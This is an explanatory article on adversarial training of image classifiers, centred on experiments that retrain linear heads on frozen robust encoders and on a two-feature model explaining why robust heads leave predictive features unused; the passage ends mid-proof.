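# Predictive features that adversarially trained classifiers leave unused: retraining linear heads on frozen robust encoders

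## Adversarial training, encoders and linear heads

Adversarial training makes a classifier more resistant to small malicious changes in its input. Researchers have studied it mostly on image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. An attacker can make an ordinary network label a ship as a frog by altering each pixel too slightly for a person to notice. A network trained on such altered pictures makes this kind of mistake much less often, but it makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures. One way to investigate this loss of accuracy is to replace the trained network's last layer and train only the new layer on unaltered pictures, keeping the rest of the network fixed.

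### A network in two parts

Experiments often use ResNet-18, a modest-sized image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. Each image x has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The encoder f consists of all the layers except the last, and it turns these numbers into a feature vector z = f(x) with 512 coordinates. A latent feature is one coordinate of z or, more loosely, one direction in the space of such vectors.

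The last layer is the head, a matrix W with 10 rows and 512 columns. It produces one score per class, and the ten scores together are the logits, Wz. For class k the score is

W_k1·z_1 + W_k2·z_2 + … + W_k512·z_512

plus a constant that the notation here leaves out. The network predicts the class with the highest score. In training, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the usual loss L, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class.

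ResNet-18 has 11.17 million parameters (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*), and only 5,130 of them, less than 0.05%, are in the head. The head's only input is z, and its weights can only set how much each feature counts for or against each class. A feature whose weight is near zero for every class has almost no effect on the prediction, however informative it is.

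### Attacks of limited size

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for a correctly classified image x as a second valid image x + δ that lies within a distance ε of x and that the network misclassifies. The definition doesn't specify which distance to use, and the two most common choices are l∞ and l2. The l∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each of the 3,072 values by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. The l2 distance is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. With an l2 limit of 0.5, the attacker can change every value by about two brightness steps, or change a single value by half its range and leave the rest unchanged.

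The standard attack for finding such a δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite its name, it performs gradient ascent on the loss, searching for the permitted image where the loss is highest.

1. Start at x, or at a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
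3. Take a step of size η uphill. Under an l∞ limit, use only the sign of the gradient, so that every value moves by η; under an l2 limit, move a distance η along the gradient itself.
4. Project: if the total change now exceeds ε, bring the image back to the nearest point within the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Return to step 2.

For the l∞ case, each step is x′ ← P(x′ + η·sign ∇L(W f(x′), y)), where x′ is the current image, y the correct label and P the projection. PGD-20 takes twenty steps. Gonçalves and colleagues test with a step size η of ε/10, so twenty steps could cover twice the distance from the original image to the limit. The gradient passes through both the head and the encoder, so changing the head also changes the attack.

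Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training chooses weights that make the average loss small on the images as they are. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, set beside it the adversarial objective, which in the notation used here is

minimise over f and W: the average over (x, y) of max L(W f(x + δ), y), with the maximum over all δ of size at most ε_tr.

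The inner maximum corresponds to the worst image the attacker could present. PGD approximates it for each batch of training images, and an ordinary gradient step then updates the weights to lower the loss on those images. The limit ε_tr is the training radius. PGD makes training slow. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty training methods on equal terms, and reports that training a ResNet-18 took 6,954 seconds with PGD and 1,996 seconds with a one-step attack. The encoder and head are trained together on the same objective, so the resulting head, called the original head, has only trained on features of attacked images.

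### What robustness costs

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack of a stated size. Pan and Yao's ResNet-18, after PGD training on CIFAR-10, has a clean accuracy of 85.35% and a robust accuracy of 44.33% at an l∞ limit of 8/255. For an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives a clean accuracy of 93.02%, and the robust accuracy of such a network is close to zero. Robustness on fewer than half the images has cost nearly eight points on ordinary ones. (The two networks come from different projects with different training recipes, so the eight points are approximate.)

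Bigger networks and more data reduce the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training but don't eliminate it. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the set reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% clean accuracy. Only two of the robust models have higher clean accuracy than an ordinary model with the same or a closely related architecture, both by about 0.4 percentage points.

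Tsipras and colleagues found that with the full training set, clean accuracy declines as the training radius grows and the attack gets stronger. With very few training images, it rose instead, especially on handwritten digits, where the attacked images acted as useful extra data.

### Why PGD alone is not enough

A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and with a weak attack the bound can be very loose. Croce and Hein traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. The second problem is easy to see from the gradient. With p_i for the probability of class i and s_i for its score, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is

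(p_y − 1)·∇s_y + the sum over the other classes of p_i·∇s_i.

When the network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so the whole expression is close to zero. In computer arithmetic it can become exactly zero, and then PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying W by a large constant can cause this without changing any prediction, so a new head with larger weights can look robust only because PGD fails in this way. One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. An improved PGD on the cross-entropy reduced accuracy only to 79.67%, while their full set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

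That full set is AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new network. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss built from ratios of score differences, which does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so it can still work when gradients vanish. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic defences. For 48 of them, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points.

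The choice of attack makes little difference to measured robustness for plain adversarial training, but more for some less standard methods. For plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, report 50.61% accuracy under PGD-20 and 46.74% under AutoAttack with an l∞ limit, and 67.92% and 66.36% with an l2 limit. One fast training method in Pan and Yao's benchmark scores 51.46% under fifty-step PGD but 38.33% under AutoAttack, and an add-on module by Gonçalves and colleagues improves accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD-20 but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. In the most extreme case, from Pan (2026), *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, a network spoiled by training with a one-step attack appeared 86% robust under three-step PGD but failed under ten steps.

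AutoAttack also gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a tighter one. RobustBench, the public leaderboard from which Bunzel took the robust models, uses AutoAttack as its standard test but still invites attacks designed against particular models.

### Robust and non-robust features

Accuracy describes a whole network, so measuring what individual features contribute requires a definition that applies to each feature. The usual one comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and define a feature as any function from images to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For a deep network, they use the inputs of the last layer as the features, so each coordinate z_j is a feature.

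A feature is useful if it correlates with the label on clean data, meaning that the average of y·z_j(x) is at least some positive ρ. It is robustly useful if the average is still at least some positive γ when an attacker picks, for each image, the permitted δ that makes y·z_j(x + δ) as low as possible. A useful, non-robust feature has a clearly positive average on clean data and a negative one under attack, so the attacker can turn it into evidence for the wrong class. Robustness depends on which perturbations are permitted, so a feature may be robust at 2/255 and non-robust at 8/255.

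Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial data set to illustrate the distinction. One input is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. The many other inputs are almost pure noise, each with a mean shifted very slightly towards the label. Suppose there are 10,000 of these noisy inputs, each with a shift of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can change every input by up to 0.06.

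| Feature | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Correlation, clean | Correlation, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strong input | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One weak input | 51% | 49% | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of all weak inputs | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.95 | −0.95 |

The average of the weak inputs is the best feature available on clean data, but it predicts worse than chance under attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this data has at most 19% robust accuracy, no matter how much training data it gets. They designed the data to have this property, and whether photographs resemble it is an empirical question. They acknowledge that a classifier both accurate and robust may exist for real images, with human vision the usual candidate.

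Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the definitions. The sum of a useful robust feature and a fragile one can count as useful and non-robust even when the fragile feature carries no information about the label. Their experiments on real images suggest that some fragile features do predict the label. Still, a single coordinate of z can easily mix robust and fragile features, and classifying it as non-robust does not show which part predicts the label.

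### Linear probing

Linear probing tests what information a feature vector contains. The experimenter freezes the encoder's weights, runs every training image through it once, and trains a new linear layer from scratch on the resulting feature vectors and their labels. The experimenter then measures the layer's accuracy on the feature vectors of test images. With the cross-entropy loss, training the layer is logistic regression, a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. High accuracy means that a weighted sum of the features is enough to tell the classes apart, but low accuracy is harder to interpret because the features may contain the information in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

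A clean-retrained head is a new linear layer trained on unmodified images, on top of a frozen encoder from adversarial training. Its accuracy on clean images does not measure its robustness, which the experimenter has to test by attacking the encoder and head together.

The clean-retrained head and the original head have the same shape and take the same 512 numbers as input, so adversarial training could have produced either one. If the retrained head does better on ordinary images, the encoder must be computing features that help with those images but that the original head leaves largely unused. It is puzzling that adversarial training would produce such features, since it trains the encoder and the head together.

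## The retraining experiment and what it found

In *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022) retrained the linear heads of robust image classifiers of several sizes while keeping the encoders frozen. With the new heads, clean accuracy usually rose and robust accuracy usually fell. Both changes were tiny for networks trained against small perturbations and much larger for networks trained against big ones.

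Carletti and colleagues had two reasons to try this. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) had reported that retraining the linear head left robustness intact, and they doubted that this held in general. They were also puzzled that robust networks classify ordinary images so poorly, even though one can reconstruct an image fairly well from their features.

### The procedure

Carletti and colleagues trained their own ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. They used l2 training radii of 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4. An l2 change of 4, spread evenly over a CIFAR image, shifts each value by about eighteen brightness steps. Training took 150 epochs (passes through the training images), and seven-step PGD generated the attacked images.

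They also tested networks for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They got these networks already trained, with l2 radii of 0.5, 3 and 5, from Salman and colleagues, who had used them in a 2020 study of transfer learning. The retraining results cover ResNet-18, the deeper ResNet-50, and a ResNet-50 with layers twice as wide.

Every network then went through the same linear probe. Carletti and colleagues put a new head V, with random weights, in place of the original head W and trained it for 15 epochs on unmodified images from the data set on which the network had originally trained. They measured robust accuracy with PGD-20, using an attack limit equal to the network's training radius. The new head's training objective is

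minimise over V: the average over (x, y) of L(V f(x), y), with f fixed.

Unlike the adversarial objective, the retraining objective has no maximum over δ, and the encoder is frozen. The new head trains only on images that the encoder had already trained on, so extra data cannot explain a gain.

### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

All figures are percentages, and the changes are in percentage points.

| Data set | ε_tr | Clean, original head | Clean, new head | Clean, change | Robust, original head | Robust, new head | Robust, change |
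|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 88.34 | 88.78 | +0.44 | 68.30 | 67.16 | −1.14 |
| | 1 | 80.14 | 82.53 | +2.39 | 51.44 | 46.77 | −4.67 |
| | 2 | 64.43 | 72.23 | +7.80 | 33.38 | 20.36 | −13.02 |
| | 3 | 59.25 | 67.69 | +8.44 | 22.85 | 8.71 | −14.14 |
| | 4 | 46.54 | 56.48 | +9.94 | 16.26 | 4.87 | −11.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 63.68 | 64.16 | +0.48 | 36.07 | 36.67 | +0.60 |
| | 1 | 57.97 | 57.60 | −0.37 | 22.50 | 21.44 | −1.06 |
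| | 2 | 49.73 | 52.34 | +2.61 | 13.07 | 8.16 | −4.91 |
| | 3 | 37.41 | 46.03 | +8.62 | 9.54 | 4.05 | −5.49 |
| | 4 | 27.42 | 39.56 | +12.14 | 6.35 | 1.67 | −4.68 |

At ε_tr = 2 on CIFAR-10, the new head correctly classifies 780 more of the 10,000 test images than the original head, but about 1,300 fewer under attack. At ε_tr = 4, its robust accuracy is 4.87%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. At ε_tr = 0.5, replacing the head makes almost no difference.

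The gain in clean accuracy grows with the training radius on both data sets, apart from one small dip on CIFAR-100. The loss in robust accuracy is smaller in points at ε_tr = 4 than at ε_tr = 3, but the original head's robust accuracy at ε_tr = 4 was only 16.26%. As a share of the original head's robust accuracy, the loss on CIFAR-10 rises with the radius from 2% to 9%, 39%, 62% and 70%. The shares on CIFAR-100 are similar from ε_tr = 1 upwards, at 5%, 38%, 58% and 74%. Carletti and colleagues took the pattern as a hint that one might sort features by how robust they are.

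They also write that retraining lowers robustness more than it raises clean accuracy. In percentage points, this is true at every radius on CIFAR-10, but not at the two largest radii on CIFAR-100. At ε_tr = 4, the CIFAR-100 network gains 12.14 points of clean accuracy, a relative increase of nearly half, and loses 4.68 points of robust accuracy, mostly because its robust accuracy was already so low.

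Robust accuracies for different radii are not comparable, because each network is tested against an attack as large as the one it trained against. The attack at ε_tr = 4 is eight times the size of the attack at ε_tr = 0.5, so the fall from 68.30% to 16.26% for the original heads on CIFAR-10 doesn't mean that training at a larger radius makes a network less robust. The figures also don't show how the ε_tr = 4 encoder with its new head would perform against an attack of size 0.5, which it could still resist quite well.

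Clean accuracy doesn't have this problem, because the test images are the same at every radius. With a new head, the ε_tr = 3 encoder reaches 67.69% on CIFAR-10, higher than the ε_tr = 2 network with its original head.

### ImageNet

| Network and measure | Head | ε_tr = 0.5 | ε_tr = 3 | ε_tr = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | Original | 65.48 | 53.12 | 45.59 |
| | Retrained | 65.85 | 55.07 | 49.18 |
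| | Change | +0.37 | +1.95 | +3.59 |
| ResNet-18, robust | Original | 55.15 | 31.05 | 21.85 |
| | Retrained | 54.20 | 27.17 | 16.93 |
| | Change | −0.95 | −3.88 | −4.92 |
| ResNet-50, clean | Original | 73.16 | 62.83 | 56.13 |
| | Retrained | 73.19 | 64.06 | 58.70 |
| | Change | +0.03 | +1.23 | +2.57 |
| ResNet-50, robust | Original | 63.41 | 38.94 | 27.78 |
| | Retrained | 62.31 | 34.53 | 22.10 |
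| | Change | −1.10 | −4.41 | −5.68 |
| Wide ResNet-50, clean | Original | 75.11 | 66.90 | 60.94 |
| | Retrained | 74.87 | 67.48 | 62.73 |
| | Change | −0.24 | +0.58 | +1.79 |
| Wide ResNet-50, robust | Original | 65.85 | 41.70 | 30.61 |
| | Retrained | 64.85 | 37.69 | 25.28 |
| | Change | −1.00 | −4.01 | −5.33 |

The changes on ImageNet go in the same direction as on CIFAR but are smaller. Part of the reason may be image size. ImageNet networks usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 49 times as many values as a CIFAR image, so the same l2 change is one-seventh as large per value when spread evenly. A radius of 5 comes to about three brightness steps per value. By that measure, the largest ImageNet radius lies between the two smallest CIFAR radii, where the CIFAR changes are also small. The measure is crude, though, since raising the radius from 0.5 to 5 still lowers the ImageNet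 ResNet-18's clean accuracy by twenty points.

The gain in clean accuracy shrinks as the network gets larger. At ε_tr = 5, it is 3.59 points for ResNet-18, 2.57 for ResNet-50 and 1.79 for the wide ResNet-50. The loss in robust accuracy stays at around five points, so ResNet-18 loses 1.4 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy gained, and the wide ResNet-50 loses 3.0. Larger networks start with higher robust accuracy, so the loss as a share of the starting value falls slightly, from 23% to 17%. The length of the feature vector can't fully explain the smaller clean gain, because the two versions of ResNet-50 both have 2,048 features but their gains differ.

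Three architectures are weak evidence of a trend. If the trend continues, a new head would help less with the much larger robust models that researchers train today. These models still have plenty of clean accuracy to recover. In each of the four categories that Bunzel examined, even the ten leading robust models trail the best ordinary model, by 6 to 21 points depending on the category.

### How much of the lost accuracy comes back

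A gain of 7.80 points is large or small depending on how much accuracy adversarial training took away. Carletti and colleagues give no clean accuracy for an ordinarily trained network in these tables, so the nearest available yardstick is the ε_tr = 0.5 network with its original head, at 88.34% on CIFAR-10. The share of the gap that retraining closes is then

(retrained clean accuracy − original clean accuracy) / (88.34 − original clean accuracy).

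At ε_tr = 2, the gain is 7.80 points out of a gap of 23.91, or 33%. The share is 29% at both ε_tr = 1 and ε_tr = 3, and 24% at ε_tr = 4. The gain keeps growing with the radius, but from ε_tr = 2 onwards the gap grows proportionally faster. On CIFAR-100, measured against 63.68%, the share is 19% at ε_tr = 2 and about a third at ε_tr = 3 and 4. On ImageNet at ε_tr = 5, it is 18% for ResNet-18, 15% for ResNet-50 and 13% for the wide ResNet-50.

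These shares fall to 27% at ε_tr = 2 and 21% at ε_tr = 4 when measured against an ordinary ResNet-18, for which Bunzel gives an accuracy of 93.02% on CIFAR-10. The training recipes differ, however.

Most of the lost clean accuracy therefore stays lost with either head. A linear probe can't show whether the missing information is absent from the features or present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

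### The missing control

The experiment replaces a head trained on attacked images, jointly with the encoder, with one trained from scratch on clean images after the encoder was frozen. The clean images may account for the whole gain in clean accuracy, but part of it may come from fitting a head to an encoder that is no longer changing.

To separate these, one would train a third head. It would start from random weights on the same frozen encoder, like the new head, but train on adversarial examples, like the original one. Write A_orig, A_adv and A_clean for the clean accuracy of the original head, the adversarially retrained head and the clean-retrained head. Then

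A_clean − A_orig = (A_clean − A_adv) + (A_adv − A_orig).

A_clean − A_adv is the effect of the clean images, and A_adv − A_orig is the effect of retraining itself. At ε_tr = 2 on CIFAR-10 the two effects add up to 7.80 points, but Carletti and colleagues report no such third head, so we don't know how much each contributes. If A_adv were about 64%, the clean images would account for the whole gain. If it were 70%, most of the gain would come from refitting a head that joint training had fitted badly.

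The results for ε_tr = 0.5 are weak, indirect evidence against a general weakness in jointly trained heads. Such a weakness should appear there too, but the new head gains less than half a point. However, larger radii make training harder, so the head's fit could also get worse. An ordinarily trained network would have been a useful check, because both its original head and its new one would have trained on clean images. Carletti and colleagues had such networks for their other experiments, but the retraining tables don't include them.

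The control matters less for explaining the loss of robustness. Training a head against attacks on a frozen encoder is a convex problem, because the loss is convex in the head's weights for any fixed perturbation δ, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. With an exact attack and enough training, the third head would therefore reach an adversarial training loss at least as low as the original head's, and its robust accuracy on test images would be unlikely to be much worse. Training on clean images is therefore very likely what reduced robust accuracy from 33.38% to 20.36%.

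Even without the control, the new head's higher clean accuracy shows that the unused information exists. The control would clarify why the original head doesn't use it.

Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, come closest to supplying it. They mainly study encoders that learn without labels, but for comparison they include a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10. On its frozen encoder they trained one head on clean images and another on attacked images, each for 25 epochs. The clean-trained head reached 84.35% clean accuracy and 46.23% under AutoAttack, and the adversarially trained head reached 83.22% and 47.00%. The clean-trained head was thus about one point better on clean images and about one point worse under attack.

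This is compatible with a much larger effect at larger radii. The encoder Luo and colleagues used has a clean accuracy between those of Carletti and colleagues' ε_tr = 0.5 and ε_tr = 1 networks, where a new head also changes little. Luo and colleagues don't list a separate result for the original head, so A_adv − A_orig remains unknown even for this network.

On other encoders, it can matter a great deal whether the head is trained on clean or attacked images. In *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning*, Ghofrani and Jamshidi (2025) used SimCLR, which trains an encoder without labels to give similar feature vectors to two altered copies of the same picture. They added attacked copies to make the encoder robust, froze it, and trained one head on clean CIFAR-10 images and another on attacked ones. The clean-trained head had 84.24%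 clean accuracy but only 1.97% under PGD at an l∞ limit of 8/255. The adversarially trained head had 72.86% clean accuracy and 16.81% under the same attack.

Both heads were trained from scratch on a finished encoder, so this eleven-point difference cannot come from a head adapting to an encoder that was still changing. However, an encoder of this kind never had an original head, so the result does not replicate the experiment of Carletti and colleagues. The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness also varies a lot between encoders. On CIFAR-100, with an encoder that Ghofrani and Jamshidi trained on sixteen crops of each picture, the two heads scored 51.83% and 51.71% on clean images. Under attack, the clean-trained head scored 6.85% and the other 19.35%, so clean training reduced robustness with almost no gain in clean accuracy.

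### Attacks, seeds and small differences

Carletti and colleagues measured robustness only with PGD-20, although AutoAttack had been available for two years. This probably matters little for a network with its original head. In Wang and Liu's l2 test of plain adversarial training, accuracy was only 1.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. It may matter more for a clean-retrained head, because once the head classifies the training images correctly, larger weights keep lowering the cross-entropy on clean images. If the weights grew large enough to weaken PGD, the true losses of robustness are bigger than those in the tables.

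The attack's step size was 1 at every radius. At ε = 4 that is a quarter of the radius, which is coarse but workable. At ε = 0.5 it is twice the radius, so every step overshoots and the projection returns the image to the edge of the permitted region. The attack then jumps between points on the edge and may miss the worst one. This makes the robust figures for ε_tr = 0.5 the least certain, and the differences there are also the smallest.

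Testing only at the training radius also doesn't show how the loss varies with attack size. In Ghofrani and Jamshidi's tests of the SimCLR encoder, the clean-trained head kept 12% of the adversarially trained head's robust accuracy at an attack size of 8/255 and 54% at 4/255. The large losses that Carletti and colleagues found at ε_tr = 3 and 4 might be much milder under smaller attacks.

They also report no repeated runs with different random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. *QShield* (2026), a study of hybrid quantum-classical networks, gives a rough idea of the variation between seeds. Its comparison model, an ordinary ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, had a standard deviation over three seeds of 0.5 points in clean accuracy and 0.7 in robust accuracy. Both heads in the retraining experiment share one encoder, so some of this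 variation cancels out when they are compared, and 0.5 points probably overstates what remains.

Six of the nineteen changes in clean accuracy in the two tables are smaller than half a point, including the only two decreases, which are for CIFAR-100 at ε_tr = 1 and the wide ResNet-50 at ε_tr = 0.5. Changes this small could be noise, so it would be unwise to read anything into them. The drops of about one point in robust accuracy on ImageNet at ε_tr = 0.5 are more believable because they are almost the same for all three networks. The gains of eight to twelve points at the larger CIFAR radii are far larger than this kind of noise.

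Carletti and colleagues state that they left the encoder's learnable parameters unchanged, but they don't mention the running averages in the ResNets' batch normalisation layers. These layers use the averages, which are collected during training but are not learnable parameters, to rescale signals inside the network. If the averages kept updating while the new head trained, they would have drifted towards the values for clean images, changing the encoder slightly.

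### Other architectures

All the networks in the two tables are convolutional, meaning they build features by sliding small filters across the image, and all were trained against l2 attacks. Carletti and colleagues suspected that the convolutional design itself limits robust networks, partly because they had found many near-duplicate feature maps in them. They proposed testing vision transformers next. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and updates each patch's features using those of all the others, so it can combine distant parts of the image from the first layer on.

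There seems to be no direct replication from 2025 or 2026, on vision transformers or any other kind of network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses similar networks. It compares many encoders by linear probing, and robust transformers rank among the best. But the heads in that ranking were trained with adversarial losses, so the results don't show how a head retrained on clean images would perform.

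The closest evidence on transformers is from an older paper by Hua, Gu and colleagues, *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023). They froze the encoders of two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet, then trained heads for other image datasets, once on clean images and once on attacked ones. For Swin-B on Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, the head trained on clean images had 87% of the robustness of the head trained on attacked images, because it used the robust encoder. They attribute only the other 13% to adversarial training of the head.

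That loss is much smaller than the 39% on CIFAR-10 at ε_tr = 2, but the comparison is weak evidence about transformers, because the encoders had trained at a small l∞ limit of 4/255 and the heads were for a new task with new classes. The original ImageNet head cannot do that task, so there is no original accuracy for a new head to improve on.

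## Why a head trained against attacks leaves predictive features unused

Adversarial training reduces the head's weights on features that an attacker can easily shift toward a wrong label, because relying on them would cause more mistakes on the attacked training images. It does this even if those features would help on ordinary images. A model with two features shows when this happens and how much it lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

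### A model with two features

The model is an illustration with invented numbers. It has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and an encoder that outputs two features,

z_i = μ_i·y + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian, independent for each feature, and has standard deviation σ_i. By changing the image within the permitted limit, an attacker can shift each feature by up to Δ_i in either direction. With only two classes, the head needs a single row of weights w, and it predicts the sign of w·z.

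On clean images, y·(w·z) has mean w·μ and variance s² = w_1²σ_1² + w_2²σ_2². The prediction is right when this quantity is positive, so

clean accuracy = Φ(w·μ / s),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The attacker moves each feature in the harmful direction, which lowers the mean by |w_1|Δ_1 + |w_2|Δ_2. For non-negative weights,

robust accuracy = Φ(w·(μ − Δ) / s).

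By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights that maximise these two expressions are

- best clean weights: w_i = μ_i / σ_i²
- best robust weights: w_i = max(μ_i − Δ_i, 0) / σ_i²

Only the ratio between the weights matters. The clean rule is a textbook result, and *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives a general form that also covers correlated noise. For data of this kind, the best classifier is linear with or without an attacker, so a more complicated head would not do better.

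Now let μ = (1, 1), σ = (1, 1) and Δ = (0.3, 1.2). The two features are equally informative on clean images, but an attack can shift the second four times as far.

| Head w | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the best robust head | 84.1% | 75.8% |
| (1, 1), the best clean head | 92.1% | 63.8% |
| (0, 1), the second feature alone | 84.1% | 42.1% |

The best robust head loses eight points of clean accuracy because it doesn't use a feature that is as predictive as the one it does use. Retraining the head on clean images recovers those eight points but lowers accuracy under attack by twelve.

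### Why zero is the right weight

Under attack, the second feature's mean in the direction of the correct class is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the feature points slightly towards the wrong class. If the head (1, 0) gives this feature a small positive weight t, the mean score under attack falls from 0.7 to 0.7 − 0.2t. If the weight is negative, the attacker pushes the feature the other way and the mean falls to 0.7 − 2.2|t|. Any nonzero weight also adds noise. The best weight is therefore zero, and more data or longer training would not change it.

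Training minimises the cross-entropy, but in this model the weights that do so have the same ratio as the weights that minimise the error rate. For any fixed s, the average loss and the error rate are both lowest when the mean score under attack is highest.

The attack depends on the head. While w_2, the head's weight on the second feature, is zero, the attacker gains nothing by shifting that feature, so it may still predict the label even on the attacked training images. Once the head starts to use the feature, the attacker has a reason to shift it. A correlation with the label on images attacked using the current head therefore doesn't prove that the head should use the feature.

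### Larger attacks, larger differences

Suppose both shifts grow in proportion to the size of the attack. An attack of size 1 produces the shifts used so far. Accuracies are percentages.

| Attack size | Best robust weights | Clean, robust head | Clean, clean head | Robust, robust head | Robust, clean head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (0.925, 0.7) | 91.9 | 92.1 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| 0.5 | (0.85, 0.4) | 90.8 | 92.1 | 82.6 | 81.2 |
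| 1 | (0.7, 0) | 84.1 | 92.1 | 75.8 | 63.8 |
| 1.5 | (0.55, 0) | 84.1 | 92.1 | 70.9 | 43.0 |

At the two smaller attack sizes, both heads use both features and differ by less than two points on either measure. The second weight of the head trained against attacks reaches zero at an attack size of 0.83. At 1.5, the clean head does worse under attack than random guessing. Carletti and colleagues' retraining results on CIFAR-10 look similar, with almost no change at the smallest radius and robust accuracy below chance at the largest.

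However, the model uses the same encoder for every attack radius, while Carletti and colleagues trained a new one for each. Their heads retrained on clean data also lost clean accuracy as the radius grew, but the model's clean head stays at 92.1%. The model can explain the difference between two heads on the same encoder, but not the loss of clean accuracy that remains with either head.

### When the two heads agree

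The best robust head and the best clean head weight features differently only if the attack affects some features more than others, relative to their means. With Δ = (0.5, 0.5), the best robust weights are (0.5, 0.5), which have the same ratio as the best clean weights, so retraining would change nothing.

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) proved in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that the best clean classifier is also the best robust one if the classes are equally common, the noise is the same in every direction and the attack has an l2 limit. But an l∞ attack can shift every feature by the same amount ε, however small the feature's mean. The best robust linear classifier therefore moves every mean towards zero by ε and drops the features whose means are closer to zero than ε. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022)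 has the same result for a group of strong features and a group of weak ones. When ε lies between the two groups' means, the weak features get a weight of exactly zero, although the best clean classifier uses both groups.

If the noise differs between features, an l2 attack also creates a conflict, but a less abrupt one. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the best robust weights for this case, crediting earlier work for closely related formulas. For independent features they are

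w_i = μ_i / (σ_i² + τ),

where τ is zero without an attack and grows with the attack limit. No weight becomes exactly zero, but a feature with a small mean and very little noise can lose nearly all its influence.

For example, suppose one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. Each alone gives 84.1% clean accuracy. Weights of 1 and 10 maximize clean accuracy, at 92.1%. If the attack has an l2 limit of about 0.51, which corresponds to τ = 1, the best robust weights are 0.5 and 0.099. These give 84.6% clean accuracy, so the second feature adds only half a percentage point to what the first gives alone. Under attack, accuracy is 69.1% with the robust weights and 1.4% with the clean weights.

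Carletti and colleagues used l2 attacks on pixels rather than features. The encoder maps the images allowed by the attack to an irregular set of feature vectors, unlike the box in the two-feature model or the sphere in Kumano's formula. A real head is therefore more likely to give fragile features small weights than to drop them entirely.

### The original form of the argument

This argument goes back to Tsipras and colleagues, who constructed an artificial data set with one strong input and many weak ones. The attacker can shift each weak input by twice its mean, so by the rule above, the best robust weight for each weak input is zero.

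Their first theorem applies to every classifier, linear or not. Write p for the probability that the strong input matches the label, at least one half, and α for the classifier's error rate on clean data. If the attacker can shift every input by at least twice the weak inputs' mean, then

robust accuracy ≤ α·p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95 and α = 1%, the limit is 19%.

The proof uses an attacker who moves every weak input by exactly twice its mean, against the label. The weak inputs of a +1 example then have the same distribution as those of a clean −1 example. Let q be the classifier's error rate on clean examples whose strong input is wrong, and r its error rate on those whose strong input is right. Then

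clean error = (1 − p)·q + p·r.

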